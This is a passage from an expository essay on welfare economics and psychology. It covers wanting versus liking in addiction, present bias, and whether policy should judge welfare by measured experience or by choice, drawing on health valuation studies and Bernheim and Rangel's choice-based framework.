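Mitrouchev is right that nobody has shown a large gap across all of ordinary life. Showing one would take complete records of instant utility for a wide range of real choices, and none of these studies has them. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the gap is unimportant, because it gives a choice of fruit the same weight as a choice of career.

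### Wanting without liking

Addiction is the most familiar case of people pursuing something they neither enjoy much nor think worthwhile. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain it by separating wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. Wanting in their sense is different from a considered plan, so a smoker who has firmly decided to quit can still want a cigarette.

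Researchers first separated wanting from liking in rats. They can measure wanting by how hard a rat works for a reward, and liking by filming its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

Many scientists in the 1980s thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) tested this by destroying dopamine neurons in rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. Wyvell and Berridge (2000) instead raised dopamine, by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. These rats worked much harder for sugar when they met a cue they had learned to associate with it, but showed no more liking when they tasted the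 sugar.

Wanting can even attach to something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) stimulated neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, when rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats repeatedly returned to the rod and shocked themselves. By the standard of revealed preference, they preferred being shocked. Unlike the man with amnesia, who uses his left-hand toaster because he has forgotten that it hurts, the rats were drawn to the rod while it was still hurting them.

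Robinson and Berridge (1993) applied the distinction to people in *The neural basis of drug craving*. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and to the sights and places associated with them. Wanting therefore grows, while liking stays the same or fades. This sensitivity can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after they have stopped needing relief from withdrawal symptoms.

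Some experiments with people support this. Lamb and colleagues (1991) let former opioid users press a lever for injections. The men kept working for a very low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, even though they reported no more effect from the morphine than from the placebo. Leyton and colleagues (2005) temporarily lowered dopamine in cocaine users, who then craved the drug less but felt just as high when they took it. Both experiments were very small.

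Larger-scale evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom take drugs that imitate dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behavior in 17 percent of those taking such drugs, compared with 7 percent of the others. This fits the theory, but it doesn't rule out that the patients also enjoyed gambling more than before.

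The evidence is weaker in people than in rats. Researchers usually have to ask people what they want and like, and someone asked how much she wants a drug may answer by predicting how much she would enjoy it. Brain scans have also often found a weaker dopamine response in people with long cocaine habits, where the theory predicts a stronger one. Robinson and Berridge reply that a scanner lacks the cues that normally set off craving. The distinction between wanting and liking seems secure, but researchers still dispute how much of human addiction it explains. Some people keep taking a drug because they still enjoy it, or because it relieves their misery.

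The distinction matters for welfare even if it explains only some cases. A strong craving for a drug raises its decision utility whether or not the person enjoys the drug or approves of taking it.

### Impatience

People can also choose against their own enjoyment without any craving or false belief, because they give extra weight to the present. Economists call this present bias. The standard model, which David Laibson made popular in 1997, values a course of action as

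value = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets now, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of later periods. The factor δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay. The factor β, which is less than 1 for a present-biased person, reduces the weight of all later utilities.

Suppose exercise feels 4 units worse than staying at home but makes a man feel 6 units better the next day. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. The day before, both effects are in the future, so he values exercising at 0.5 × (−4 + 6) = 1 and plans to go. When the time comes, he values it at −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1 and stays at home. Staying at home loses him 2 units of total utility, even though he forecast his feelings correctly on both days.

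The office workers who ordered snacks a week ahead behaved this way. When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let them change their minds, and far more of them took an unhealthy snack than had ordered one. Hunger can't be the whole explanation, because this also happened among workers who were equally hungry on both occasions.

Some people foresee the problem and try to restrict their own choices. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11 percent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. Signing up is good evidence that a smoker regards her future smoking as a mistake, because she would gain nothing by penalizing smoking she expected to approve of.

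A present-biased person makes conflicting judgments, however, and someone has to decide which one counts. According to Mitrouchev, Kahneman dismissed short-sighted preferences because they fail to maximize total utility. That reason is decisive only if one already accepts total utility as the standard. Asking the chooser is more neutral, but the answer can depend on when one asks, as the table shows.

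| Source of the gap | Example | Would the chooser call the choice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Misprediction | Ordering a warm coat because today is cold | Usually yes, once she finds out how the outcome feels. She may never learn how the alternative would have felt |
| Misremembering | Repeating the longer cold-water trial | Probably yes if she sees the full record of her pain, but not while she relies on memory |
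| Wanting without liking | Taking a drug that no longer gives much pleasure | Often yes, sometimes even while choosing |
| Impatience | Skipping planned exercise | Usually yes beforehand and afterwards, but often not at the moment of choice |
| Aims other than happiness | Choosing a practical career to support a family | Usually no, even if she correctly expects to be less happy |

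## The case for and against judging welfare by experience

Economists usually judge a policy by what people would choose or say they would pay for. If people often choose what they enjoy less, this method will sometimes recommend policies that make their lives feel worse. Several economists and psychologists have therefore proposed using measured experience instead. Their argument runs as follows:

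1. How life feels to a person is at least a large part of that person's welfare.
2. People mispredict how outcomes will feel and misremember how past ones felt.
3. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of how outcomes feel.
4. Researchers can measure how outcomes feel.
5. Governments should therefore judge policies by measured experience.

The conclusion could mean that governments should use measured experience as one kind of evidence, or as the only kind. The premises support only the first reading. The second would require the premise that only feeling matters to welfare.

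Proponents differ over how much policy should rely on experience. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, the economist Richard Layard argued in 2005 that governments should aim to maximize happiness rather than income. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, more tentatively explore the possibility of basing economic appraisal on experience, and consider the day reconstruction method as an alternative to asking people what they would pay for something like a cleaner river. Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler, in a 2006 article, mainly defend the claim that people fail to choose what they will enjoy. That claim challenges the view that choice and welfare are the same, but it doesn't establish what governments should do.

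Dolan and Kahneman (2008) apply the argument to illness in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*. They conclude that decision utility is unlikely to provide meaningful data about experiences, and that economists should develop measures of experience. Health is a good test of this proposal because researchers have asked patients both how they feel and what they would give up to be well.

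### How health economists value an illness

Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as some fraction of that. To find the fraction, researchers can use the time trade-off. They ask someone to imagine living ten more years with the illness and to say how much of that time she would give up to spend the rest in full health. If she would give up 18 of the 120 months, a year with the illness counts as (120 − 18)/120 = 0.85. In another method, the standard gamble, she says what risk of death she would accept for a cure. Both methods measure decision utility, although the choices are hypothetical.

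In Britain and most other countries, researchers put these questions to the general public. Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, argues that the answers measure fear. A sighted person asked about blindness has no experience of it, so she reports how much the idea frightens her. The question also makes her focus on blindness, and she imagines a blind person who is focusing on it too.

Kahneman illustrates the second problem with an unpublished study of cars by Jing Xu and Norbert Schwarz. How much pleasure people said they got from their cars had a correlation of 0.35 with the cars' value, but how much they had enjoyed that morning's commute had no correlation with it. People enjoy owning a good car when they think about it, but they seldom think about it on the way to work.

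Patients generally rate their own condition higher than the public does. Using patients' ratings therefore makes cures look less valuable, but it makes saving the lives of people who are already disabled look more valuable. Suppose the public rates a year with some disability at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.85. Curing one patient for a year then gains 0.4 QALYs by the public's rating but only 0.15 by the patients'. Keeping a patient alive for another year with the disability gains 0.6 QALYs by the public's rating and 0.85 by the patients'.

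### Colostomy and dialysis

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Kahneman describes a 2006 study by Dylan Smith, Ubel, Loewenstein and others that compared people with a colostomy, people whose colostomy had been reversed, and healthy people. The three groups reported nearly the same mood, which Kahneman says he finds almost impossible to believe. Current patients remembered being much happier before the operation than healthy people actually are. Former patients remembered their time with the colostomy as hell.

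In a time trade-off that Loewenstein and Ubel report, the median current patient would still give up 18 months out of ten years to be rid of their colostomy. Kahneman says the loss of quality was twice as large in former patients' answers. Former patients have lived in both states, like Pareto's man who has eaten both meals, but they have to judge the colostomy from memory, just as current patients have to judge normal life from memory.

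Studies of dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, found an even larger conflict. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had patients and healthy people report their mood on handheld computers at random times for a week. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* reports no evidence that the patients were less happy. Yet in earlier research by George Torrance, many dialysis patients were willing to give up over half of their remaining years to have working kidneys.

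The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* lists only 49 respondents for the study of mood, with healthy controls matched to the patients by age, sex, race and education. The patients' average mood was slightly lower than the controls'. A sample this small could easily miss a modest difference, but it is unlikely to have missed one large enough to justify giving up half a lifetime for a cure, if mood were all that patients cared about.

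### What each standard implies for spending

To apply these results to a budget, suppose that reversing a colostomy costs $30,000 and gives the patient ten years of normal bowel function. The cost is invented, and so is the small difference in mood in the last row, since the study found little or no difference.

| Basis for the valuation | Loss per year with a colostomy | QALYs gained by reversal | Cost per QALY |
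|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients' trade-offs | 0.15 | 1.5 | $20,000 |
| Former patients' trade-offs | 0.30 | 3 | $10,000 |
| Mood | 0.01 | 0.1 | $300,000 |

A health service willing to pay up to $50,000 per QALY would fund the operation if it judged the benefit by either set of trade-offs, but not if it judged by mood.

The value of a kidney transplant depends on whether welfare is judged by what patients would choose or by their mood. If patients on dialysis would give up half their remaining years to be well, ten years on dialysis are worth only five healthy ones, and a transplant that restores normal health for those ten years gains five QALYs. Judged by mood, ten years on dialysis are worth nearly ten healthy years. Dialysis then looks like an excellent way to save a life, and there is little reason to pay for a transplant unless it helps the patient live longer. Loewenstein and Ubel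 warn that a government relying on experience alone might not count even an increase in paraplegia as a loss of welfare.

Judging welfare by experience would also direct money toward conditions that the usual methods may undervalue. Kahneman explains adaptation largely by attention. He describes being paraplegic as a part-time state, because a paraplegic person laughing at a joke or enjoying a meal is not thinking about the paralysis. Chronic pain and depression are exceptions because they keep holding a person's attention. People who fear paralysis more than depression may therefore be wrong about which would make life feel worse.

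Kahneman proposes measuring this kind of suffering with the U-index, the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest negative feeling was more intense than its strongest positive one. Among American women, the average was about 18 percent. The worst-off tenth accounted for close to 40 percent of all the unpleasant time, which is why he thinks a government trying to reduce suffering should start with mental illness and chronic pain. He estimates that eliminating commuting would lower the index only from 18 to about 16.5 percent.

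The U-index avoids some of the disputes over happiness scales because it requires people only to compare two of their own feelings. A respondent who stretches all her ratings by the same proportion gets the same score. But the index gives an hour of agony the same weight as an hour of mild irritation. Kahneman accepts that it probably understates how unequally suffering is distributed, since people who suffer frequently also tend to suffer more intensely.

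### Whether patients report their feelings accurately

Perhaps the patients are worse off than they say. If so, better measurement would remove the conflict between their moods and their trade-offs. Loewenstein, Ubel and their collaborators tested several ways patients could be overstating their well-being.

Patients might overstate their happiness when they know that a study is about their illness. To test this, the researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from a university studying life satisfaction in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with their lives.

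Patients might also use the rating scale differently from healthy people. Someone who has been very ill may call an ordinary day an 8 because she is comparing it with her worst days. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested this with people who had diabetes or emphysema, a lung disease. Before rating the illness, patients and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If illness had shifted the patients' scales, they should have rated these circumstances higher too. Patients rated them no higher than healthy people did, but they rated their own illness higher and ranked it as less severe relative to the other circumstances. A shift of the whole scale could not have produced that difference in ranking.

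These results make it hard to dismiss the patients' reports, but both studies asked for overall judgments about a life or an illness, not for feelings at a particular moment. Even a perfect record of mood can give little weight to something that matters a great deal. Loewenstein and Ubel give the example of someone who lost a loved one years ago and whose mood is normal apart from brief spikes of grief. A device that prompts the person to report their mood a few times a day will rarely catch a spike, and the average will hardly change when it does.

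### Why patients would give up years of life

If the moods are real, the trade-offs need another explanation. Loewenstein and Ubel think people care about what they are able to do as well as how they feel. A man on dialysis may be in good spirits and still regret that he can't take a job abroad. They also mention Sigmund Freud, who evidently knew how his pain felt but refused any medicine stronger than aspirin while he was ill, because he wanted to think clearly.

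But the patients may be making the same mistake as the public. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the dialysis patients believed their mood would have been much better if they had never had kidney disease. The healthy participants' moods suggest that the patients were wrong. A patient who would give up ten years of life for working kidneys may expect them to make her happier than they would. If so, her answer rests on a forecasting error, and a defender of the experience standard could reasonably disregard it.

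Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence against this. In one study, people thought about how their feelings about good and bad events in their own past had faded. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a second study, people did the same exercise before answering time trade-off and standard gamble questions about paraplegia, colostomy, amputation and chronic pain. The exercise had no significant effect on what they would give up to avoid any of the four. People who expected to be fairly happy with a disability still seemed willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid it.

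This supports the view that people value health for more than its effect on mood. The evidence would be stronger if it came from patients, since people judging a condition they don't have may still fear it even after they raise their forecasts. Researchers could test this more directly by showing dialysis patients how happy healthy people are, then asking how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Until someone does this, the trade-offs probably reflect both a real concern for what illness prevents and an exaggerated idea of how good it would feel to be well.

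### Why Loewenstein and Ubel reject both standards

The patients' trade-offs could suggest that choice is the better standard after all. Loewenstein and Ubel disagree, because people also make choices that conflict with their own values. In one experiment, participants imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations:

| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cured without complications | 80% | 80% |
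| Cured, but with a complication | 0% | 4% |
| Died of the cancer | 20% | 16% |

The complications were a colostomy, chronic diarrhea, intermittent abdominal pain, and a wound infection that takes a year to heal, each with a 1 percent chance. More than 90 percent of people said they would prefer each of these to death. The second operation therefore gives most people a better outcome in 4 cases out of 100 and the same outcome in the rest, yet most of them chose the first. Loewenstein and Ubel think people give too much weight to small chances of something unpleasant. People were difficult to talk out of this choice.

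Loewenstein and Ubel argue that a government should not judge welfare by choices alone or by experience alone. Choices can reflect anything a person cares about, including freedom and meaning, but they also reflect her mistakes. Measuring experience can reveal some of these mistakes, but it leaves out whatever doesn't affect how she feels. For decisions about public spending, Loewenstein and Ubel suggest assembling a random sample of the people concerned, having experts tell them how patients in various conditions actually feel, and giving them time to deliberate about what to fund.

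This is a sensible way to use both kinds of evidence, but the group's informed choice still decides the outcome. If the group learns that dialysis patients are in good spirits and votes to spend heavily on transplants anyway, the vote stands. A follower of Layard would object that the group has chosen less happiness than it could have had. The proposal also depends on people believing the experts, and Loewenstein and Ubel admit that even policymakers may not, because the findings are so counterintuitive.

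### Is welfare a sum of pleasant moments?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while they floated in a tank believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If the refusal is reasonable, there must be more to welfare than experience. A defender of judging welfare by experience can reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike upheaval. These worries are hard to set aside even when people are told to ignore them, so the refusals are weak evidence about welfare. The thought experiment also doesn't refute the claim that feeling is a *large part* of welfare, since somebody who refuses the machine can still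 think that a life of constant pain is a bad one.

In a 2010 essay on hedonism and welfare economics, the philosopher Daniel Hausman criticized Kahneman's proposal itself, arguing that welfare is not a sum of pleasant moments and that happiness is too ambiguous an idea for economists to rely on. He accepted that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but thought economists would do better to keep measuring welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied.

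People's judgments about dying give some support to the claim that welfare is not a sum. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a 2004 study by Bryce and colleagues, in which participants compared imaginary patients who died at 70 after 30 days in intensive care. One patient was in pain, had no control over his surroundings, and took no part in decisions about his treatment, and his family had no support. The others were better off in one or all of these respects. Participants shortened the life of each better-off patient until the two lives seemed equally good overall. The median participant took 8.3 months off the life of the patient who was better off in all four respects.

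This is hard to explain as a sum of experience. Let a month of healthy life be worth h. For 8.3 healthy months to balance one better month at the end, the improvement in that month must be worth 8.3h. If the better final month felt as good as a healthy one, which is generous, the worse one would have to be worth h − 8.3h = −7.3h. Each day of it would be over seven times as bad as a healthy day is good. Severe pain might be that bad. But the median was more than seven months for each improvement on its own, including support for the family, and it is much harder to believe that such support made so large a difference to how the patient felt.

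A defender of the sum can call this another case of duration neglect. The focusing illusion may also have led participants to exaggerate the importance of the last month. These errors may explain part of the result, but someone who would give up healthy months for her family's sake isn't necessarily miscounting her own pleasures, because she may not be trying to maximize them.

Kahneman had already conceded much of Hausman's point in his hybrid view. In the 2007 lecture he noted that the correlation between experienced happiness and life satisfaction was only about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after allowing for random error, so neither could substitute for the other. He thought the search for a single measure of utility was bound to fail, and that policymakers should look at several measures and take responsibility for weighing them.

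Hausman's alternative also has difficulties, because preferences are good evidence of welfare only when people understand what they are choosing. Most of the participants who chose between the cancer operations picked the one that was worse by their own standards. His objection shows that total experienced utility isn't the same as welfare, but not that preferences are always the better evidence.

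### People who adapt to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that measures of happiness are unfair to people who have been deprived for a long time. A landless laborer or a woman with no rights in her household may learn to enjoy the little they have, because constant misery would be unbearable. A government that judges their welfare by how they feel will conclude that they need little help. Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as going to school, staying healthy or taking part in public life.

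People don't adapt to everything, which partly answers the objection from adaptation. Hunger and untreated illness often hurt, and measures of experience will pick that up. But they can miss deprivations that don't hurt. A girl who never learns to read may feel no daily pain about it, especially if nobody she knows can read either.

The studies of patients also don't settle whether deprived people use the scale in the same way as others. The diabetes and emphysema patients could remember better health, whereas the girl has never known anything better. Her report may be misleading if she says she is very happy because she can't imagine being happier. But if she really does feel wonderful, the objection is to judging welfare by experience at all, and better measurement won't answer it.

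Her case also counts against judging welfare by choice, as Sen recognized. Someone who has given up hope of an education may stop wanting one, and then she won't sacrifice much to get it. By contrast, dialysis patients' moods have largely recovered, but they still want to be well, so we can see their loss in their choices even though we can't see it in their moods. When deprivation has lowered both a person's expectations and her desires, we can't tell what she lacks from either her mood or her choices.

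Hope can get in the way of adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, but those whose colostomies might be reversible did not. If mood were the only standard, a surgeon would have a reason to let patients believe that a reversible colostomy was permanent, at least while they waited for the next operation, yet few people would think this was good for the patients.

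Someone who cares only about experience can object that deceiving patients damages trust and causes misery later. That is probably true, and it may be reason enough not to deceive them. But this objection depends on the patients finding out, and many of them would say they were wronged as soon as they were deceived.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics also worry that a government that measures experience will overrule people for their own good. Kahneman and colleagues replied in 1997 that their findings remove one argument against paternalism but don't supply an argument for it, and that reply still applies. For example, a doctor's belief that a patient picked the more painful treatment doesn't give the doctor the right to pick for him.

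Loewenstein and Ubel would have doctors tell patients how people with a given condition feel from day to day, so that patients don't choose out of mistaken fear, but would leave the decision with the patient. Some decisions don't overrule anybody. A city building a highway has to choose the number of lanes, and evidence that long commutes make people unhappy is relevant to that choice.

The charge has more force when the government controls the money. If a health service refuses to pay for colostomy reversals because the patients are in good spirits, the operation is still allowed, but a patient who can't afford it will go without something for which she would give up a year and a half of her life. Officials will have decided for her that it would do her little good. They may reply that they can't pay for every treatment, and that the same money might relieve a severe depression. This is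 a fair defense of their priorities, but it doesn't entitle them to tell her that she has lost nothing.

### Which premises survive

The objections here don't refute the claim that feeling is a large part of welfare, though Nozick, Hausman and Sen give reasons to think it isn't the whole. They also don't refute the claim that people mispredict and misremember how they feel, though the size of the errors varies a good deal from one situation to another.

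Choices are therefore poor evidence of how an outcome feels when they depend on a bad forecast or a misleading memory. They may still be good evidence of welfare, because people may choose something for reasons that have nothing to do with feeling. The claim that experience can be measured is well supported for comparisons of one person's episodes, but less so for comparisons of different people or whole lives.

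Together these premises justify giving measured experience some weight in public decisions, and a lot of weight where the outcome is mainly how people feel, as with chronic pain, depression, noise or an unpleasant medical procedure. They don't justify using it alone to decide how much to spend on restoring kidney function or teaching people to read.

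## Judging welfare by choice when choices are inconsistent

Economists can judge welfare by what people choose instead of how they feel, but the same person may choose differently when nothing important has changed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Others said, for each of the same sums, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash, so they faced the same options. Yet the median value of a mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers, probably because giving up a mug feels like a loss. An economist who wants to respect the students' own judgment has to decide which of these valuations reflects it.

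One proposal is to judge welfare only by choices that don't conflict. Another is to judge it by what people would choose if they made no mistakes. The economist Robert Sugden would instead stop ranking outcomes for people and look at what they are free to choose.

### Relying on choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe each choice by a menu and a frame. The menu is the set of available options. The frame is any condition that may affect what a person chooses but doesn't affect how good the outcome is for her, such as how a shop displays its goods, which option she gets if she does nothing, or how far in advance she decides.

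They then define a relation, P*, that ranks one option above another only if the person's choices never point the other way:

x P* y if she never chooses y, in any frame, from a menu that also includes x

Suppose a woman is ordering food for a meeting next Thursday, when she will have just had lunch. She can order cake, fruit or salad, and her ranking of them depends on how hungry she is when she orders.

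| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry when ordering | Cake | Fruit | Salad |
| Full when ordering | Fruit | Salad | Cake |

Her hunger on Thursday would be part of the outcome, because it affects how much she enjoys the food, but her hunger today is only a frame. She prefers fruit to salad in both frames, so fruit P* salad. She prefers cake to fruit when she is hungry and fruit to cake when she is full, so P* doesn't rank those two. It doesn't rank cake and salad either. If the organizer replaces her salad with fruit, she is better off. If he replaces her fruit with cake, P* doesn't determine whether she is better off. Cake and fruit are both acceptable orders, since nothing on the menu ranks above either.

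In this example, P* means agreement between the two frames, because she has a consistent ranking in each. Bernheim and Rangel's definition also covers choices that don't form a consistent ranking. Suppose a shopper picks strawberry jam when a shop has only one other flavor but buys nothing when it has thirty. Thirty flavors may overwhelm her, or she may never have wanted jam much. P* is compatible with both explanations, so buying strawberry jam and buying nothing are both acceptable.

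P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked cake above fruit, fruit above salad, and salad above cake. Then, from a menu of all three, the woman could not choose fruit (because cake is there), salad (because fruit is there), or cake (because salad is there). But she has to choose something, so P* cannot rank them this way.

In a 2016 paper, Bernheim shows that P* is the only relation that meets three requirements:

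1. It never runs in a circle.
2. If a person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
3. If she chooses an option in a frame that counts, nothing else on that menu ranks above it.

By the second requirement, an acceptable relation must contain every ranking in P*. If P* does not rank x above y, then in some frame the person chooses y from a menu that includes x, so the third requirement rules out ranking x above y. The relation therefore can't contain anything beyond P*. Economists who accept all three requirements can still disagree about which frames count, but once they agree on the frames, they must all use P*.

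Bernheim and Rangel think economists can respect choices simply because they are choices, and don't claim that choices reveal a hidden preference. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, mentions two other possible reasons to respect choices: they may be good evidence of well-being, and governments may work better if they generally defer to them.

### When a choice does not count

If an economist ignores what the woman orders when she is hungry, P* gives a complete ranking: fruit, then salad, then cake. If he ignores what she orders when she is full, it gives a different complete ranking, with cake at the top. He needs a reason to ignore one set of orders. He can't say that an order conflicts with her true preferences, because he has to know which orders are mistakes before he can infer her true preferences from the others.

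Bernheim proposes a test that avoids this circle. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options, given the information she had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. Suppose a woman picks a yellow box because she remembers seeing bananas in it. It actually contains pears, and if she had remembered correctly, she would have taken the red box, which contains apples. We should then disregard her choice of box when judging her welfare, but still use her preference for apples over pears. If she instead prefers pears to apples, she would have picked the yellow box anyway, so her choice isn't a mistake even though she misremembered what was inside.

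The test also gives a sensible answer about the man with amnesia, who would presumably avoid the left-hand toaster if somebody reminded him of the shock. It works similarly for many students in the cold-water experiment, who misjudged which trial had hurt less and would probably have chosen the shorter one if they had seen their pain records. An economist can therefore call these choices mistakes without defining welfare as experience.

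For the woman ordering food, the result of the test depends on whether she predicts her wants correctly. If she is hungry now and overestimates how much she will want cake after lunch on Thursday, as research on projection bias suggests, her order rests on a false belief. If the meeting were just before lunch, the order she placed on a full stomach would be suspect instead. If she correctly predicts how the cake will taste on Thursday and still wants it, both of her orders count.

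Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi that applies the test to investments. One offer is $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days, and the other is $24 in 15 days. The first comes to 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or $23.97, so the two are practically the same. If a man would pay $12 for the first and $16 for the second, the difference doesn't show which price is wrong. But if he also fails a quiz on compound interest, there is good reason to think he misunderstands the first offer and understands the second. The investment is then worth $16 to him, and if he refuses the first offer at a price of $14, he loses $2 of value by his own standards.

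The researchers used this method to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. People who took it understood the subject much better, and on average they correctly valued the complicated investments more highly. But their decisions were no better overall. They had responded to the lesson's motivational parts rather than its explanations, so they raised their valuations even when those had not been too low. Measuring only knowledge and average behavior would have made the lesson look successful.

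The test can also stop economists from dismissing a choice too quickly. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found in 2009 that shoppers bought less when the price on the shelf included sales tax than when the cashier added it. The three economists treated the purchases made without tax on the label as mistakes. Bernheim objects that, according to their own survey, shoppers knew about the tax. The label may have reminded shoppers of the tax or made them dwell on handing money to the government. In the second case, neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, and both should count.

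### How much P* leaves undecided

The most common complaint about P* is that it is too coarse. A single odd choice in an unusual frame is enough to remove a ranking. If the woman who always prefers fruit to salad orders salad once, after reading an alarming article about sugar, P* no longer ranks any of her three options. The more situations an economist studies, the fewer rankings are likely to remain.

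How much this matters depends on the decision. Bernheim gives the example of a man whose lowest selling price for two football tickets varies between $50 and $60 depending on the frame. Whichever frame is right, the tickets are worth buying for him at $45 but not at $65. His choices leave the question open only at prices between $50 and $60. For someone whose value for a mug ranged from $3.12 to $7.12, the undecided range would be $4, which is more than the lower value.

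Sometimes a large conflict between frames has little effect on the conclusion about welfare. Many American employers enroll workers in a pension plan at a default contribution rate, and workers tend to stay at that rate as though changing it would cost them a great deal. Economists disagree about whether to treat this apparent cost as real. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov found that treating it as real made surprisingly little difference to their comparison of possible default rates, because only workers who change their contribution bear the cost, and it is small for most of them.

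When P* leaves too many options unranked, economists can rank more of them by ignoring more frames, but they have to use their own judgment about which frames to ignore. Bernheim and Rangel consider several rules for this and find problems with each. An economist could go with what a person chooses most often, but a rare frame may be the only one in which somebody explained the options properly. He could keep only choices that are consistent with one another, but any choice is consistent when taken alone. He could ask the person which of her choices should count, but her answer would be another choice made in another frame. After lunch she may tell him to ignore what she orders when she is hungry, and before lunch she may tell him the opposite.

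Bernheim's test is better than these rules because it depends on whether people misunderstood the facts. But it identifies no mistake when people know the facts and weigh them differently on different occasions. A man who plans to exercise tomorrow but then stays at home may have understood both options each time. Economists often side with the plan. Bernheim points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and he wonders whether economists who favor plans are successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them.

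Economists also need judgment to separate the frame from the outcome. If the woman ordering food cares about having chosen it in advance, the time of her order is part of what she gets, and her two orders don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision for her. The color of a car would stay the same, so it is part of the outcome, but the moment she chose the car would not, so it is part of the frame. This rule is meant to make her choices useful to someone deciding on her behalf, and it can be wrong about what she cares about.

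### Whether people have a total to report

Infante and colleagues warn that economists can't get around these gaps by going back to asking people how well off they are, because the focusing illusion makes those answers depend on context too. More fundamentally, Bernheim doubts that people have an overall level of experienced utility before a researcher asks about it. At a given moment he might be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work, worried about a family conflict, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without having any single sensation that combines them. He thinks people combine their feelings only when they have a reason to, such as making a choice or answering a question, and that the weights they use depend on the occasion.

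Bernheim's evidence for this is mostly introspection. Kahneman assumed instead that the brain continuously evaluates whether things are going well or badly. If Bernheim is right, even instant utility is partly something people work out when a researcher asks for a rating.

Another difficulty is how to weight feelings from different times when adding them up. Researchers can learn how people feel by messaging them at random moments, but not how much weight people give to one year compared with the next. Kahneman and colleagues take the weights from their axioms, while Bernheim takes them from the person's own choices.

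If people work out these judgments on the spot, they improvise their choices too. Bernheim accepts this, which is one reason he allows choices to conflict. He still prefers choices to survey answers because people who are choosing weigh everything that matters to them in order to pick the best option, and a policymaker acting for them has the same aim. When they answer a survey, they are deciding what a word like "happy" means. He imagines a woman at a party who says she would be happier with wine but takes soda because she has to drive home. Someone who relied on her answer would give her wine, ignoring her need to drive.

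This argument is less convincing when people choose for somebody else's sake. A student who chooses a practical career over his passion so that he can support his family isn't trying to pick what is best for himself. His choice may accurately show what he wants and still be a poor guide to his own welfare.

Bernheim also suspects that people hide unhappiness. In pilot surveys he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 out of 7, although such ratings were common for past happiness. People who predicted what they would *report* after a bad event also gave higher numbers than people who predicted how they would feel. These findings are preliminary. Bernheim also suggests that colostomy patients report normal moods because they have come to use the scale differently. This claim has weaker support, since Lacey and her co-authors found no such shift in patients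 with other illnesses.

Reports of feeling are still useful in Bernheim's framework. If people who buy houses far from work underestimate how unpleasant the commute will be, the reported satisfaction of people who already commute can help predict where buyers would live if they knew. The reports then serve as evidence of informed choice, so a researcher doesn't have to decide whether happiness or life satisfaction is the right measure and can use whichever predicts choices better, or both.

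### What people would choose without mistakes

Bernheim's test corrects only people's beliefs about their options, but other economists have proposed correcting more. John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that welfare depends on the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Their actual preferences may differ because of ignorance, carelessness or strong emotion.

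Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a similar idea to nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that keep all the options available. They say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves." In their view, people choose badly when they do something they would not have done with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

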